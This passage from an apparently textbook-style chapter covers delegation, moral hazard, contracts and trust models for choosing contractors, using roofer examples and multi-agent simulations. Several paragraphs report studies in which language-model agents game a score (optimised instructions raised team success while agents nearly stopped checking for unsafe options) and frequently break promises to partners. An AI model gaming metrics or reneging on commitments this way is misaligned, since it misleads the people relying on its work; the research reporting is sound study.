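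The contractor may also dislike risk. Under the payment of 37.5, the roofer spends 20 and gets nothing in one careful repair out of ten. A large firm can average this over many roofs, but a roofer who needs the money for rent may ask for more or turn the job down. A fixed wage would protect him but remove his reason to work carefully. With a risk-averse contractor, the client therefore has to compromise between limiting the contractor's risk and rewarding careful work, and in Kraus's analysis it ends up with less than it would get from a contractor that is indifferent to risk. Even imperfect monitoring, such as a camera at the site, may then be worth having.

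The client may also measure the wrong thing. The income of Kraus's cleaning companies depends mostly on the amount of garbage and its value for recycling, so a robot paid a share of that income has little reason to pick up worthless litter.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives another example, a game in which each of two agents chooses from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up an easy reward, and it can then post a warning. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the score, which depended partly on both agents choosing correctly. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, so a client paying for team success would have paid in full for agents that had almost stopped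 checking. The unsafe option had always been the one that looked most valuable, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero.

### What repeated dealings can replace

A client with more work to give can offer the next job as part of the reward. Suppose the homeowner is now a landlord, and after each repair there is a 90% chance that she will need another. She keeps the same roofer until one of his roofs leaks, then switches to an equally good one. Let *W* be the total profit that a careful roofer can expect from her, starting with the current repair:

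*W* = 0.9*p* − 20 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *W*

The last term is there because he gets the next job only if this roof stays dry and she has another. Success now brings him *p* and a 90% chance of further work worth *W*, so the first condition becomes

*p* + 0.9*W* ≥ 37.5

The lowest payment that gets the roofer to work carefully is about 25.1 instead of 37.5. The landlord expects about 67.4 from each repair, and the roofer's expected profit per repair drops from 13.75 to about 2.6. He still works carefully because he would lose the later jobs as well as the payment if the roof leaked.

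Her rule dismisses a careful roofer after one piece of bad luck. Kraus describes a more patient rule, in which the client keeps a running total of results and compares it with the total it would expect from the agreed effort. If the shortfall exceeds a certain margin, the client switches permanently to the less generous terms it would offer for a single job. The margin grows with the number of jobs, but less than proportionally. A careful contractor will therefore rarely exceed it through bad luck, while one that always slacks falls further short with every job and eventually exceeds it.

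In the roofing example, careful work should keep about 90 of 100 roofs dry, and quick work about 50. If the landlord drops any roofer with fewer than 80 dry roofs, she will wrongly drop a careful one less than once in a thousand and almost never keep one who always does quick work. A roofer who does quick work on only a few jobs is much harder to detect. When there are only a few jobs, a contractor that gets lucky early can put in less effort later and still have an acceptable average. For two jobs, Kraus cites a finding that the client should commit in advance to a second payment that rises with the outcome of each job.

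This works only if the contractor expects to meet the client again, or at least to keep the same identity. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect.

### Language-model agents as contractors

A client that hires a language-model agent usually sees the output, but not which model produced it or how much computation it took. Many providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) argue that this gives a contractor reason to pad its answers or secretly use a cheaper model. They propose paying the contractor a share α of the result's value instead.

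In this model, more tokens improve the answer by less and less, up to a ceiling *M* that depends on the language model. Each language model also has a threshold τ, the smallest share at which the contractor would spend any tokens on it. If the contractor's share α is above τ, its best choice gives an answer of quality *M*(1 − τ/α). The client keeps a fraction (1 − α) of that quality, and the amount it keeps is largest when α is the square root of τ.

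Suppose, for illustration, that a cheap model has a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, while a better one has a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.1. If the contractor's share is 20%, it uses the cheap model and the client keeps about 38. The contractor switches to the better model only when its share passes roughly 50%, which leaves the client with about 36. The client therefore prefers the contractor to use the weaker model.

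Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formulas to six pairs of real models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simulated clients and contractors that learned by trial and error settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. Those questions have known answers, but a client that cannot grade the work accurately would have trouble setting a payment that is a share of its quality.

Malenfant tested whether language models respond to such payments. He scripted the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent that could pay to check. GPT-5.6 Sol began checking at almost exactly the share that made it profitable, with an average error of 0.013. When checking would leave them worse off, Claude Opus 4.8 still checked in 46.3% of decisions and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both had correctly identified which choice would earn them more.

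Fable did not show this generosity in the full game, where its partner was another copy of the model. Its rate of checking fell to 5.6% at a fee of 0.15, even though the pair would have scored more if both had checked at any fee below 0.30. A client could not safely infer from the first test that Fable would work hard without being paid to.

Wyse and colleagues let language models negotiate their own contracts. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and each step requires them to give up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips, the other with blue, and each also has two green chips. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left, or nothing if it doesn't get there. On 20 of the 80 boards both players can reach the goal without help, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only the red player can.

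In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later steps and can break those promises. Before the first move, they may also negotiate one of three kinds of contract. Two kinds list the squares that each player will pay for. A program enforces the first. The second stays in ordinary language, and a separate model reads the negotiation before each move and decides what the players agreed. Under the third kind, a player that finishes gives the other some of its points. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself.

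| Contract | Share of the maximum joint score | Games in which both finished | Informal promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Squares, enforced by a program | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Shared points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

Only the program-enforced contract over squares clearly helped. Players with the ordinary-language version made fewer further deals, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. Bad enforcement does not explain why this version failed, since the judging model made 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves.

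Models differed widely in how often they kept promises. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its informal promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. In a separate test on boards where neither player could finish alone, Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 and kept 6 of its 102 promises. It averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. The program-enforced contract protected the honest partner and also benefited the promise-breaker, raising GPT-4.1's average to 48.5 and Qwen-3-30B's to 65.2.

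The contracts helped players less if they could finish alone. On boards where only the red player could do so, the program-enforced contract raised the blue player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the red player's. Depending on the contract, both players scored more than they could have alone in only 6% to 10% of those games. The red player therefore often had little reason to sign under Kraus's second condition.

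These results don't show that language models are selfish by nature, because each player's instructions included the line "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score." The experiment also didn't involve hidden effort, since both players could see every move and a program could check whether a chip had changed hands. Each game was a single encounter, so neither player could earn or lose a reputation.

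## Estimating whether a contractor will succeed

A client that has hired a contractor before can use the contractor's record to estimate whether it will succeed, but a short record is weak evidence. Suppose a landlord has given one roofer ten jobs, and eight of the roofs stayed dry. She has given another roofer two jobs, and both roofs stayed dry. The second roofer has the higher success rate, 100% to 80%, but a roofer who fails half the time would still get two jobs right in a row one time in four.

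### Estimates from past results

A common correction is the beta estimate. For a contractor with *s* successes and *f* failures,

trust estimate = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The first roofer has a trust estimate of 9/12 and the second has 3/4, so both are at 0.75. A roofer with no record gets 1/2.

The formula assumes that each contractor has a fixed probability *p* of success, and that before the first job the client considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. A contractor with probability *p* produces a particular run of *s* successes and *f* failures with probability *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. After seeing the run, the client weights each value of *p* in proportion to this probability. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its average is the trust estimate. This average equals the contractor's success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary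 failure to its record.

The narrower the curve, the more certain the estimate. Its standard deviation is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*) / (*s* + *f* + 3), where *m* is the trust estimate. This is about 0.12 for the roofer with ten jobs and 0.19 for the one with two. The estimated chance that a roofer fails more often than he succeeds is about 3% for the first and 12.5% for the second.

If she has only one roof to repair, this difference doesn't matter, because each roofer has the same estimated chance of keeping it dry. If she has many, she has some reason to try the less familiar roofer, because she can keep him if he turns out to be excellent and go back to the other if he doesn't do well.

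Jøsang and Ismail built a rating system for online marketplaces on this formula in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). A result can be partly good, so a job that leaves the roof dry but the garden full of broken tiles might count as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure. They also weight each job by its value, which keeps many trivial jobs from dominating the record.

#### Forgetting old results

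The assumption of a fixed *p* is often wrong. A roofing firm may lose its best worker, or a contractor may get careless once it has a good reputation. ElSalamouny (2009) calls the plain beta model static because it represents a contractor's behaviour by one probability that never changes.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the client multiplies the old totals of successes and failures by λ. With λ = 1 it forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 only the latest result counts. They test this on a record of 25 good results followed by 25 bad ones. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, the trust estimates for two values of λ are:

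| Point in the record | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 25 successes | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| After 5 failures | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| After 25 failures | 0.50 | 0.14 |

If a contractor succeeds 25 times and then fails 25 times, a client that forgets nothing still estimates its chance of success at 50%. But forgetting discards good evidence about contractors that haven't changed. With λ = 0.9, the discounted totals of successes and failures never add up to more than ten jobs, so the estimate cannot exceed 0.92 even for a contractor that always succeeds. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.75. The right λ depends on how quickly contractors change, which the client usually has to guess.

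#### One record or several

Ability depends on the kind of task, so a single record can mislead. Suppose a roofer has succeeded on nine of ten slate roofs and one of five flat ones. His combined record puts his chance of success at 0.65. Separate records give 0.83 for slate roofs and 0.29 for flat ones, so the landlord knows which jobs to offer him.

A client can also keep separate records of different aspects of a contractor's work. Griffiths's *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust* starts from the observation that a contractor may finish late, do the task badly or not complete it at all. A landlord who records these separately can choose a punctual roofer over a more careful one when rain is forecast.

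But each division leaves fewer results in each record. If the landlord deals with six roofers and distinguishes ten kinds of roof, she has 60 records to fill and would need 600 repairs to get ten jobs in each.

#### Adding other clients' results

A client with too few results of its own can ask other clients for theirs. In *A Probabilistic Trust Model for Handling Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, by Patel, Teacy and colleagues, the client relies on its own experience with a contractor and turns to third parties when it lacks that experience.

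Jøsang and Ismail's system combines reports by adding up the successes and failures. If a landlord has hired a roofer once, successfully, her own estimate of the roofer's chance of success is 0.67. A neighbour's report of six successes and one failure raises the totals to seven and one, and the estimate to 0.80. The reports have to cover different jobs, because if two neighbours both reported the same job, the landlord would count it twice.

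She may also want to give less weight to a neighbour she hardly knows. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's own record. If the reporter has *g* good ratings and *b* bad ones, and reports *s* successes and *f* failures, the successes count as

2*gs* / ((*b* + 2)(*s* + *f* + 2) + 2*g*)

The formula for failures is the same, with *f* in place of *s* in the numerator. If the neighbour has 1,000 good ratings and no bad ones, his seven jobs count almost in full. With three good ratings, they count as 1.75 jobs, and the landlord's estimate becomes 0.74. With no ratings, they don't count.

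In their marketplace, these ratings describe how the reporter behaved as a trading partner. An excellent plumber may be a poor judge of roofs, and an honest trader may still have a reason to praise a friend. (The section on false reports covers witnesses who lie.)

### Estimates from causes

A record of results doesn't show what caused them, so if a roofer failed on three winter jobs, the landlord doesn't know what to expect from him in June. She also has no record for a roofer who has just moved to town.

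In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of trust, the client instead estimates the chance of success from its causes. It forms beliefs about whether the contractor can do the task, whether it will do it, and whether outside conditions will help or hinder the work. The client holds each belief to some degree and combines the three into a degree of trust. It considers delegating only if that trust exceeds a threshold, which may depend on how much the goal matters.

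Their group uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of causes and effects, to combine the beliefs. Each node stands for something like "ability" and holds a number for the degree to which it is present. The map is "fuzzy" because it uses degrees instead of a plain yes or no. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each has a weight, which is negative if the cause works against the effect. To find a node's value, the computer multiplies the value of each cause by the weight of its arrow and adds up the products. It repeats this across the map until the values stop changing.

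*From Manifesta to Krypta*, by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, presents a map of this kind with its weights. Ability has a weight of 1, and disposition, which includes willingness, has a weight of 0.5. The internal factors are ability, disposition and the client's past experience, if it has any. In determining trust, internal factors have a weight of 1 and outside conditions have a weight of 0.5.

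Take two roofers whom the landlord has never hired. Roofer A has an ability of 0.8 but a willingness of only 0.3. Roofer B has an ability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.9. In neutral conditions the map gives

roofer A: 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95

roofer B: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05

so the landlord would choose B. If B would have to work in conditions rated −0.4, he would lose 0.2 and she would choose A. A last step squeezes the totals into the range from −1 to 1 without changing their order.

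The result is a score that can rank the bidders, but it isn't a probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean nine successes in ten jobs. Adding the factors also lets high ability make up for low willingness. A roofer with perfect ability and a willingness of 0.1 would score 1.05, the same as B, although he will hardly try.

### Six agents in a simulated contract net

*Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2005) compares clients that use records with clients that reason from causes. Its simulated contract net has six agents with the same set of tasks to get done, and each can act as client or contractor. At the start, the program gives every agent a random ability for each kind of task and a single random willingness for all tasks. The environment also helps or hinders each agent on each task, and these influences change at random during the simulation.

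In the basic version, the agents take turns announcing a task. The others reply that they can do it and say in what environment. The client awards the task to one of them or keeps it. If the contractor succeeds, the client earns one credit, and nothing otherwise. Since all tasks are worth the same and awarding them costs nothing, the credits measure how well each client chooses.

#### Hits and tries

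A contractor normally needs three hits to complete a task. The number of tries it gets is ten times its willingness, rounded up. On each try, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the contractor scores a hit if the number is below its ability. The environment raises or lowers the chance of a hit but doesn't affect the number of tries.

Under these rules, roofer A gets three tries and needs a hit on every one:

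0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Roofer B gets nine tries and fails only if he scores fewer than three hits:

1 − (0.4⁹ + 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ + 36 × 0.6² × 0.4⁷) = 0.975

A is the better roofer on any single try, but he completes 51% of his tasks, while B completes 97.5%. The perfectly able roofer with a willingness of 0.1 gets one try, so he never completes a task. The map's score of 1.05 does not reflect this.

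The environment can matter just as much. If it lowers B's chance of a hit from 0.6 to 0.1, he completes only about 5% of his tasks.

#### Records against causes

The first experiment compares six ways of choosing a contractor:

- The random client picks anyone.
- The best-ability client picks the contractor with the highest ability for the task.
- The best-willingness client picks the one with the highest willingness.
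- The statistical client picks the one with the highest share of successes so far. It spends the first half of the simulation giving tasks to everyone to build up its records, and only the second half counts towards its results.
- The cognitive client combines ability and willingness in a fuzzy cognitive map.
- Another cognitive client adds the environment to its map.

Falcone and colleagues ran 250 simulations with 100 tasks. Both cognitive clients beat the statistical one when a task required three hits. For a harder version that required five, they give the average credits:

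| Client | Credits |
|---|---|
| Random | 26.24 |
| Best ability | 40.58 |
| Best willingness | 48.0 |
| Statistical | 49.86 |
| Cognitive | 57.08 |
| Cognitive, with environment | 61.43 |

Willingness matters more than ability here because a contractor with a willingness of 0.4 or less gets at most four tries and so cannot score five hits. Roofer A would never complete a task, while Roofer B would complete 73% of its tasks.

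The statistical client did barely better than the one that picked the most willing contractor. This is probably because a contractor's ability varies from task to task in this simulation, while its willingness stays the same. When the statistical client averages over all tasks, a contractor's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks cancel out, so the average mostly reflects its willingness.

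In three further experiments, the statistical client built its records without any influence from the environment, then used them in a normal, purely helpful or purely harmful environment. All clients did better in the helpful environment and worse in the harmful one, where the statistical client had more trouble than the others.

#### Wrong information

The cognitive clients knew every contractor's true ability and willingness, which would rarely happen in practice. Falcone and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with errors of 2.5% to 40% in these clients' knowledge of the contractors and the environment. The cognitive clients' performance declined as the errors grew, but even at 40% they did better than the statistical clients.

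This is the most useful result in the chapter for anyone designing a client, because it suggests that rough knowledge of the causes can be enough. How far it extends depends on the type of error, which Falcone and colleagues describe only as noise. Random errors would have made a bad contractor look worse about as often as better, but a contractor that exaggerates to get work errs only in its own favor, and the least able contractors have the most room to exaggerate.

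#### Time

In the next experiments the agents no longer took turns, so reading and comparing bids took time. With 500 tasks, cognitive clients that took account of the environment again did significantly better than one that didn't. How heavily they weighted the environment made no significant difference.

Falcone and colleagues then added a client that awards the task to the first bidder whose degree of trust exceeds a threshold, much as node 25 could take the first satisfactory bid in Smith's sensor network. All the other clients except the random one waited for all six offers. The new client still earned more credits than the statistical one and saved a lot of time. If each bidder had a one-in-three chance of exceeding the threshold, it would read 2.7 offers on average instead of six.

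A higher threshold makes the quick client more selective and slower. The best setting depends on how much time the client has and how many agents are bidding, so Falcone and colleagues don't recommend a particular one.

#### Prices

Up to this point, every contractor cost the same. In the eighth experiment, each contractor asks a price between 0 and 90 credits that varies randomly around the average of its ability and willingness. The client pays half when it awards the task and the other half only if the contractor succeeds. The client earns 100 credits for each completed task.

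Suppose one contractor asks 70 and succeeds nine times in ten, and another asks 40 and succeeds seven times in ten. The client's expected profit is

first contractor: 0.9 × 100 − 35 − 0.9 × 35 = 23.5

second contractor: 0.7 × 100 − 20 − 0.7 × 20 = 36

so the less reliable contractor is the better choice. Over 200 tasks, a client that weighed trust against price made by far the most profit, although it completed fewer tasks than clients that looked only at trust. The client that always took the cheapest offer did worst, because in this simulation cheap contractors are usually bad ones.

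These results depend on prices being high. Falcone and colleagues chose them that way deliberately, and note that with prices between 1 and 10 the cost stops mattering and the client that considers only trust does better. (The next section explains how a client can combine trust with price.)

#### Progress reports

The last experiment lets the client watch the work and change its decision. Every contractor gets ten attempts. On each attempt, the program first tests the contractor's willingness, which determines whether it acts at all, and then its ability, which determines whether it succeeds. This makes the tasks slightly harder. Without help or hindrance from the environment, A would complete about 44% of them and B about 97%.

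After each try, the contractor may send the client a report of whether it tried, whether it succeeded and how many hits it has so far. Falcone and colleagues call a contractor's tendency to send such reports its controllability. The client may withdraw the task once, before the final message arrives, and announce it again. It does so if more than half the tries have passed and the contractor has fewer than three hits.

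Clients that preferred contractors with high controllability did significantly better over 200 tasks than clients that ignored controllability. More reports gave them more chances to notice a failing contractor in time. Similarly, a landlord might choose a slightly less skilled roofer who sends photographs of the work every evening.

But the rule for withdrawing is crude. Suppose a contractor has a 50% chance of a hit on each try and has two hits after six tries. The client withdraws the task, although the contractor had a 94% chance of getting the one more hit it needed. An equally good replacement, starting from zero with ten tries, would have a 95% chance of succeeding. The client gains almost nothing by switching, and it loses if it has to pay for a second award.

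### Whether the comparison was fair

Falcone and colleagues conclude that reasoning from causes gives a client a significant advantage over relying on a single measure of past success, but their simulations support a narrower claim.

The program gave the cognitive client each contractor's ability and willingness, which determine the result, while the statistical client had to rely on successes and failures. Falcone and colleagues call it "quite predictable" that an algorithm with access to the real process would choose better, so they ran the test with errors in the cognitive client's information. But even a client with 40% errors receives an estimate for every contractor and every task without hiring anyone.

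The statistical client was also weaker than it needed to be. It kept one success rate for each contractor, averaged over all tasks and environments, whereas the landlord with slate and flat roofs would have kept two, one for each type of roof. Separate records would have let the client learn which contractor was good at what, but would have needed a longer training period. The client also ranked contractors by their raw share of successes, so it would prefer one with two successes in two jobs to one with nine in ten. The beta estimate reverses that order, giving 0.75 for the first and 0.83 for the second.

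Falcone and colleagues also state that all the data from the bidders are true. In a real contract net, the client would get much of its information about ability from the bids, which could be false. A contractor's willingness would be even harder to judge, since few contractors would admit that they give up easily. A record of results has the advantage that a contractor can improve it only by doing good work, at least as long as the client observes the results itself.

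The experiments are therefore best read as measuring how much good information helps a client. In the version with five hits, clients that knew contractors' ability and willingness got about 7 more tasks in 100 completed than clients that used averaged records, and clients that also considered the environment got another 4. Falcone and colleagues planned to let cognitive clients learn from experience, which would be a fairer test of the method. For example, a client that receives enough progress reports to separate willingness from ability could estimate the first from how often a contractor tries and the second from how often its tries succeed.

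### Inferring hidden traits from visible signs

Clients in everyday life often judge ability without being told about it and without a track record to consult. A tourist boarding a bus in a strange city trusts the driver to be able to drive it because the driver is in uniform and sitting at the wheel. *From Manifesta to Krypta* models this kind of inference. Its title uses terms that Bacharach and Gambetta introduced in 2001. Krypta are the hidden traits that determine how well an agent performs, and manifesta are the visible signs of them.

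#### Categories of doctor

In the simulation, clients choose among 100 contractors for medical tasks. Each contractor belongs to a professional category, such as dentist or surgeon, and a temperament category, such as careful, impulsive or distracted. The client can see both categories, but it knows only the range each category allows for a trait, not the contractor's exact value. For example, a highly skilled dentist has a manual skill between 80 and 100, and a cautious person has an attention score in the same range.

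Tasks have minimum requirements for the same traits, and the client compares these with each category's ranges. For example, a dental operation requires an attention score of at least 90. That is halfway up the range for cautious people, so their category gets a match of 0.5 for attention. If cautious people are spread evenly over the range, half of them meet the requirement. A requirement below the range gives a match of 1, and one above it gives 0. The client averages the matches, drops the contractors whose categories match poorly, and uses the fuzzy cognitive map to choose among the rest.

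Falcone, Piunti and colleagues compared six clients over 200 rounds, repeating each setting 30 times. A score of 1 means that the client chose the best contractor available. At least 30% of the contractors always had the right speciality for the task. The columns show how strongly the environment could raise or lower the result of a dental operation:

| What the client uses | No influence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
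|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Own past results only | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Categories and environment | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The client that used only its own past results tried all 100 contractors before settling on the best one. With no influence from the environment, it therefore performed at chance level (0.52) for about 100 rounds and at the maximum for the other 100, for an average of 0.76. The client that combined categories with past results had to try only the suitable dentists and found the best one after about 25 rounds. Once both clients had found the best contractor, they performed equally well. Categories save the client time, but this would make almost no difference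 to its average performance over several thousand rounds with the same contractors.

By contrast, a client that uses only categories does well from the first round but never improves, because it doesn't learn which of the good dentists is the best.

More information did not always help. When the environment's influence was only 5%, the client that used all the information scored 0.93, while the client that ignored the environment scored 0.97. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues suspect that the first client's map gave the environment too much weight.

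Categories also help less when the task doesn't require one particular category. Clients that combined categories with past results needed about 50 rounds to find the best contractor for a cancer treatment that required two specialities, and about 75 for an infection that required none. For the infection, using categories alone scored 0.92, using past results alone scored 0.84, and choosing at random scored 0.68.

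Two assumptions make these results look better than a client could expect in practice. The signs are never deceptive, so every contractor that looks like a dentist is one. The designers also wrote the ranges for each category by hand, from common sense rather than data about doctors. They acknowledge that their statistical client was naive. In any case, a client that filters by category will miss an excellent contractor from an unlikely category, because it never gives that contractor a first job.

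#### Learning what the signs mean

Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues (2011), in *Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories*, dropped the assumption that the client knows in advance which categories suit a task. They also replaced five of the 100 contractors in every round. The average contractor stays for only about 20 rounds, so a client that had to try each one individually would never keep up with the arrivals. But a client that has learned about paediatricians as a category can apply that knowledge to new paediatricians.

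Three clients choosing contractors to treat chickenpox learned from their own results which signs went with success. One used a small neural network, one used a decision tree that sorted contractors into stereotypes, and one used a fuzzy cognitive map that adjusted its own weights. The map learned fastest, with predictions within 0.1 of the actual results after 16 rounds, compared with about 32 for the neural network. But the client using the neural network ended up choosing better contractors, with an average score of about 0.95 against 0.85. The decision tree's predictions remained irregular.

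Venanzi and colleagues also tested a client that starts with the wrong idea. They gave one map a weight of 0.17 for paediatricians, when the correct weight for the task was 0.83. After about 50 rounds, the weight had risen to 0.88 and the map predicted results accurately. A map that started with the correct weights needed only about 6 rounds. A client can therefore unlearn a prejudice in this setting, but only by hiring a large number of contractors, many of them unsuitable, and seeing how they do.

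The maps adjusted more slowly to weaker signs. The task description also included a request for a female doctor, but the map that started with no preference ended with a weight of 0.52 for women and 0.48 for men.

In this experiment the client's beliefs were wrong, but the contractors' signs were genuine. If surgeons could pass themselves off as paediatricians, the sign would be a less reliable indicator of success, and a client that learned from its results would gradually give it less weight. Genuine paediatricians would then find it harder to get a first job, because their sign would no longer distinguish them.

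## Choosing among bids by trust, price and quality

A trust estimate helps a client only if it changes whom the client hires. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiated repeatedly in groups and rated each other after every game. Their ratings were accurate, but agents given no guidance on using them did not get significantly better outcomes than agents that ignored trust. In a contract net, the client needs a rule for choosing among bids based on trust estimates, prices and promised quality.

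### Where a trust estimate can enter the protocol

The client can use its estimates at four points:

- *Announcement.* The client can announce the task only to agents it trusts. Node 25 broadcast to everyone, but in the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* the client announces to a list of candidates. A short list saves messages, but an agent that isn't on it cannot bid.
- *Threshold.* The client can discard bids from contractors below a minimum level of trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reputation as a public record and leaves each client to set its own threshold for each task. A landlord might accept a roofer for her garden shed and reject him for her house.
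- *Ranking.* The client can weigh trust against price and quality when it compares the remaining bids.
- *Doing the task itself.* The client can compare the best bid with its own chance of success and its own costs.

### Highest trust, lowest price or expected gain

Suppose the landlord has bids from three roofers, Ames, Bell and Cole, and pays the full price when she awards the job. Her expected gain from each bid is

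expected gain = trust × value of the repair − price

| Roofer | Price | Trust | Expected gain if the repair is worth 100 | If it is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 20 | 0.6 | 40 | 16 |
| Bell | 45 | 0.95 | 50 | 12 |
| Cole | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 8 |

A client that always picks the most trusted contractor hires Bell for both jobs, and one that always picks the lowest price hires Cole. A client that maximises expected gain hires Bell for the job worth 100 and Ames for the job worth 60. The choice switches from Ames to Bell at a job value of about 71, where Bell's greater reliability is worth the extra 25 he charges.

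Cole is never the best choice, because his bid is worth accepting only if the repair is worth more than 33, and above that value Ames offers a larger gain.

The landlord could also patch the roof herself. If this costs her 15 in time and materials and works half the time, she expects to gain 35 on the job worth 100 and 15 on the job worth 60, so she should still hire someone for those jobs. She should do a repair worth 40 herself, because she expects to gain 5 that way and only 4 by hiring Ames.

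The rule has to match the terms of payment. If she pays only for a dry roof, her expected gain is trust × (value − price). For the job worth 60, this gives 24 for Ames, 14.25 for Bell and 15 for Cole, and Bell becomes the best choice only above a value of about 88. In practice the roofers would probably ask for more under these terms, because they would bear the cost of bad luck. (In the 2005 experiment with prices, clients paid half at the award and half on success.)

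She should also count any damage a failure would do. If a leak would ruin furniture worth 40, the expected gains on the job worth 60 become 0 for Ames, 10 for Bell and −20 for Cole. The ranking is then the same as for the job worth 100, because preventing 40 in damage is worth as much as 40 in extra value.

Expected gain requires a probability, so a client cannot use it with the scores from a fuzzy cognitive map, which only rank contractors. It is also sensitive to errors in that probability. If Bell's true chance of success were 0.85 instead of 0.95, he would be no better than Ames for the job worth 100, and the landlord would need to see a few dozen of his roofs to tell which figure was right.

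### Weighing several kinds of trust

In Griffiths's model, a client keeps four trust values for a contractor, each between 0 and 1. They represent the client's trust that the contractor will complete the task, keep to the price, finish on time and deliver the expected quality. The client combines these values with the contractor's advertised price and quality.

The client raises each of these six factors to the power of a weight and multiplies the results. The weights add up to 1, and a larger weight gives a factor more influence. Because a lower price is better, the client replaces each price with the highest price on offer plus 1, minus the contractor's own price. It also converts each trust value to a whole number from 1 to 10 by multiplying it by 10 and rounding up.

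Griffiths works through a choice between two contractors, α and β:

| Factor | α | β | Weight, success first | Weight, price and quality first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | 8 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Advertised quality | 9 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Trust: success | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Trust: price | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Trust: timeliness | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Trust: quality | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

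With the first set of weights, α scores 6.74 and β scores 5.41. With the second, α scores 5.97 and β scores 6.12, so the client switches from α to β without any new information about either contractor. A client can therefore use the same records for an urgent job and for one where it mainly wants good value.

The second choice also shows that good marks for price and quality can make up for a low mark for success. If β's 0.42 for success were a probability, the client would have hired a contractor that was more likely to fail than succeed. The expected-gain rule prevents this by multiplying the whole value of the task by the chance of success.

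The price factor causes another problem because it depends on the most expensive bid. With the first weights, α's score is 25% higher than β's. If a third contractor bids 20 and loses, α's lead shrinks to 7%, although nothing about α or β has changed.

Griffiths rounds trust values so that a client doesn't choose one contractor over another because of a trivial difference, such as 0.50001 against 0.5. A small difference can still affect the choice, since 0.50 becomes 5 and 0.51 becomes 6.

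In his simulation, 30 agents shared computing power and each had 500 tasks to give out. With a mix of reliable and unreliable agents, clients that chose the lowest price had 3,902 failures and clients that chose the highest advertised quality had 1,313. Both did worse than clients that chose at random. Unreliable agents in this simulation tended to advertise high quality, and so did cheap ones, so these clients were drawn to the worst contractors. (The next section deals with such claims.)

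Clients that used Griffiths's method, which keeps four trust values for each contractor, had the fewest failures, provided they divided trust into more than ten levels. Clients that kept a single overall value had equally few. With more than about 20 levels, the quality of completed work under Griffiths's method was 30% higher than under the other methods, and clients spread their tasks over more contractors. Clients with a single value usually gave every task to one agent, because they treated tiny differences in trust as real.

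Better work cost more. With 25 or more levels, Griffiths's method had the highest price per completed task, although this price excludes the cost of failed attempts. When most agents were reliable, the weights made little difference.

### Contract nets with reputation built in

Griffiths's clients rely on their own records, while *DRAMa* (Kravari, Ustyantseva and Bassiliades, 2018) includes reputation in the contract net's messages. The client broadcasts a task with a maximum price. Each interested agent replies with its own price, its reputation, how sure it is of success and the result it expects to deliver. The client chooses a contractor using a private formula and, after the work, sends feedback equal to a tenth of the price. The contractor adds this amount to its reputation if it succeeded and subtracts it if it failed.

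This scoring rule penalizes contractors more for failing at larger jobs, but the score is a poor measure of reliability. At a price of 50, each success adds 5 points and each failure removes 5. A contractor that succeeds 60% of the time can expect to gain 40 points over 40 jobs, while one that succeeds 95% of the time can expect only 36 points over 8 jobs. A client that compares the totals would therefore prefer the less reliable contractor. Each contractor also updates its own score and reports it in its bids, so the score is easy to falsify.

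Kravari and colleagues tested the system with 15 agents over 82 auctions. Agents that pursued expensive tasks gained and lost the most reputation, while the reputations of cautious agents changed more slowly. Every task got a contractor. However, they did not compare the system with another award rule, so the test doesn't show that the system helped clients choose better.

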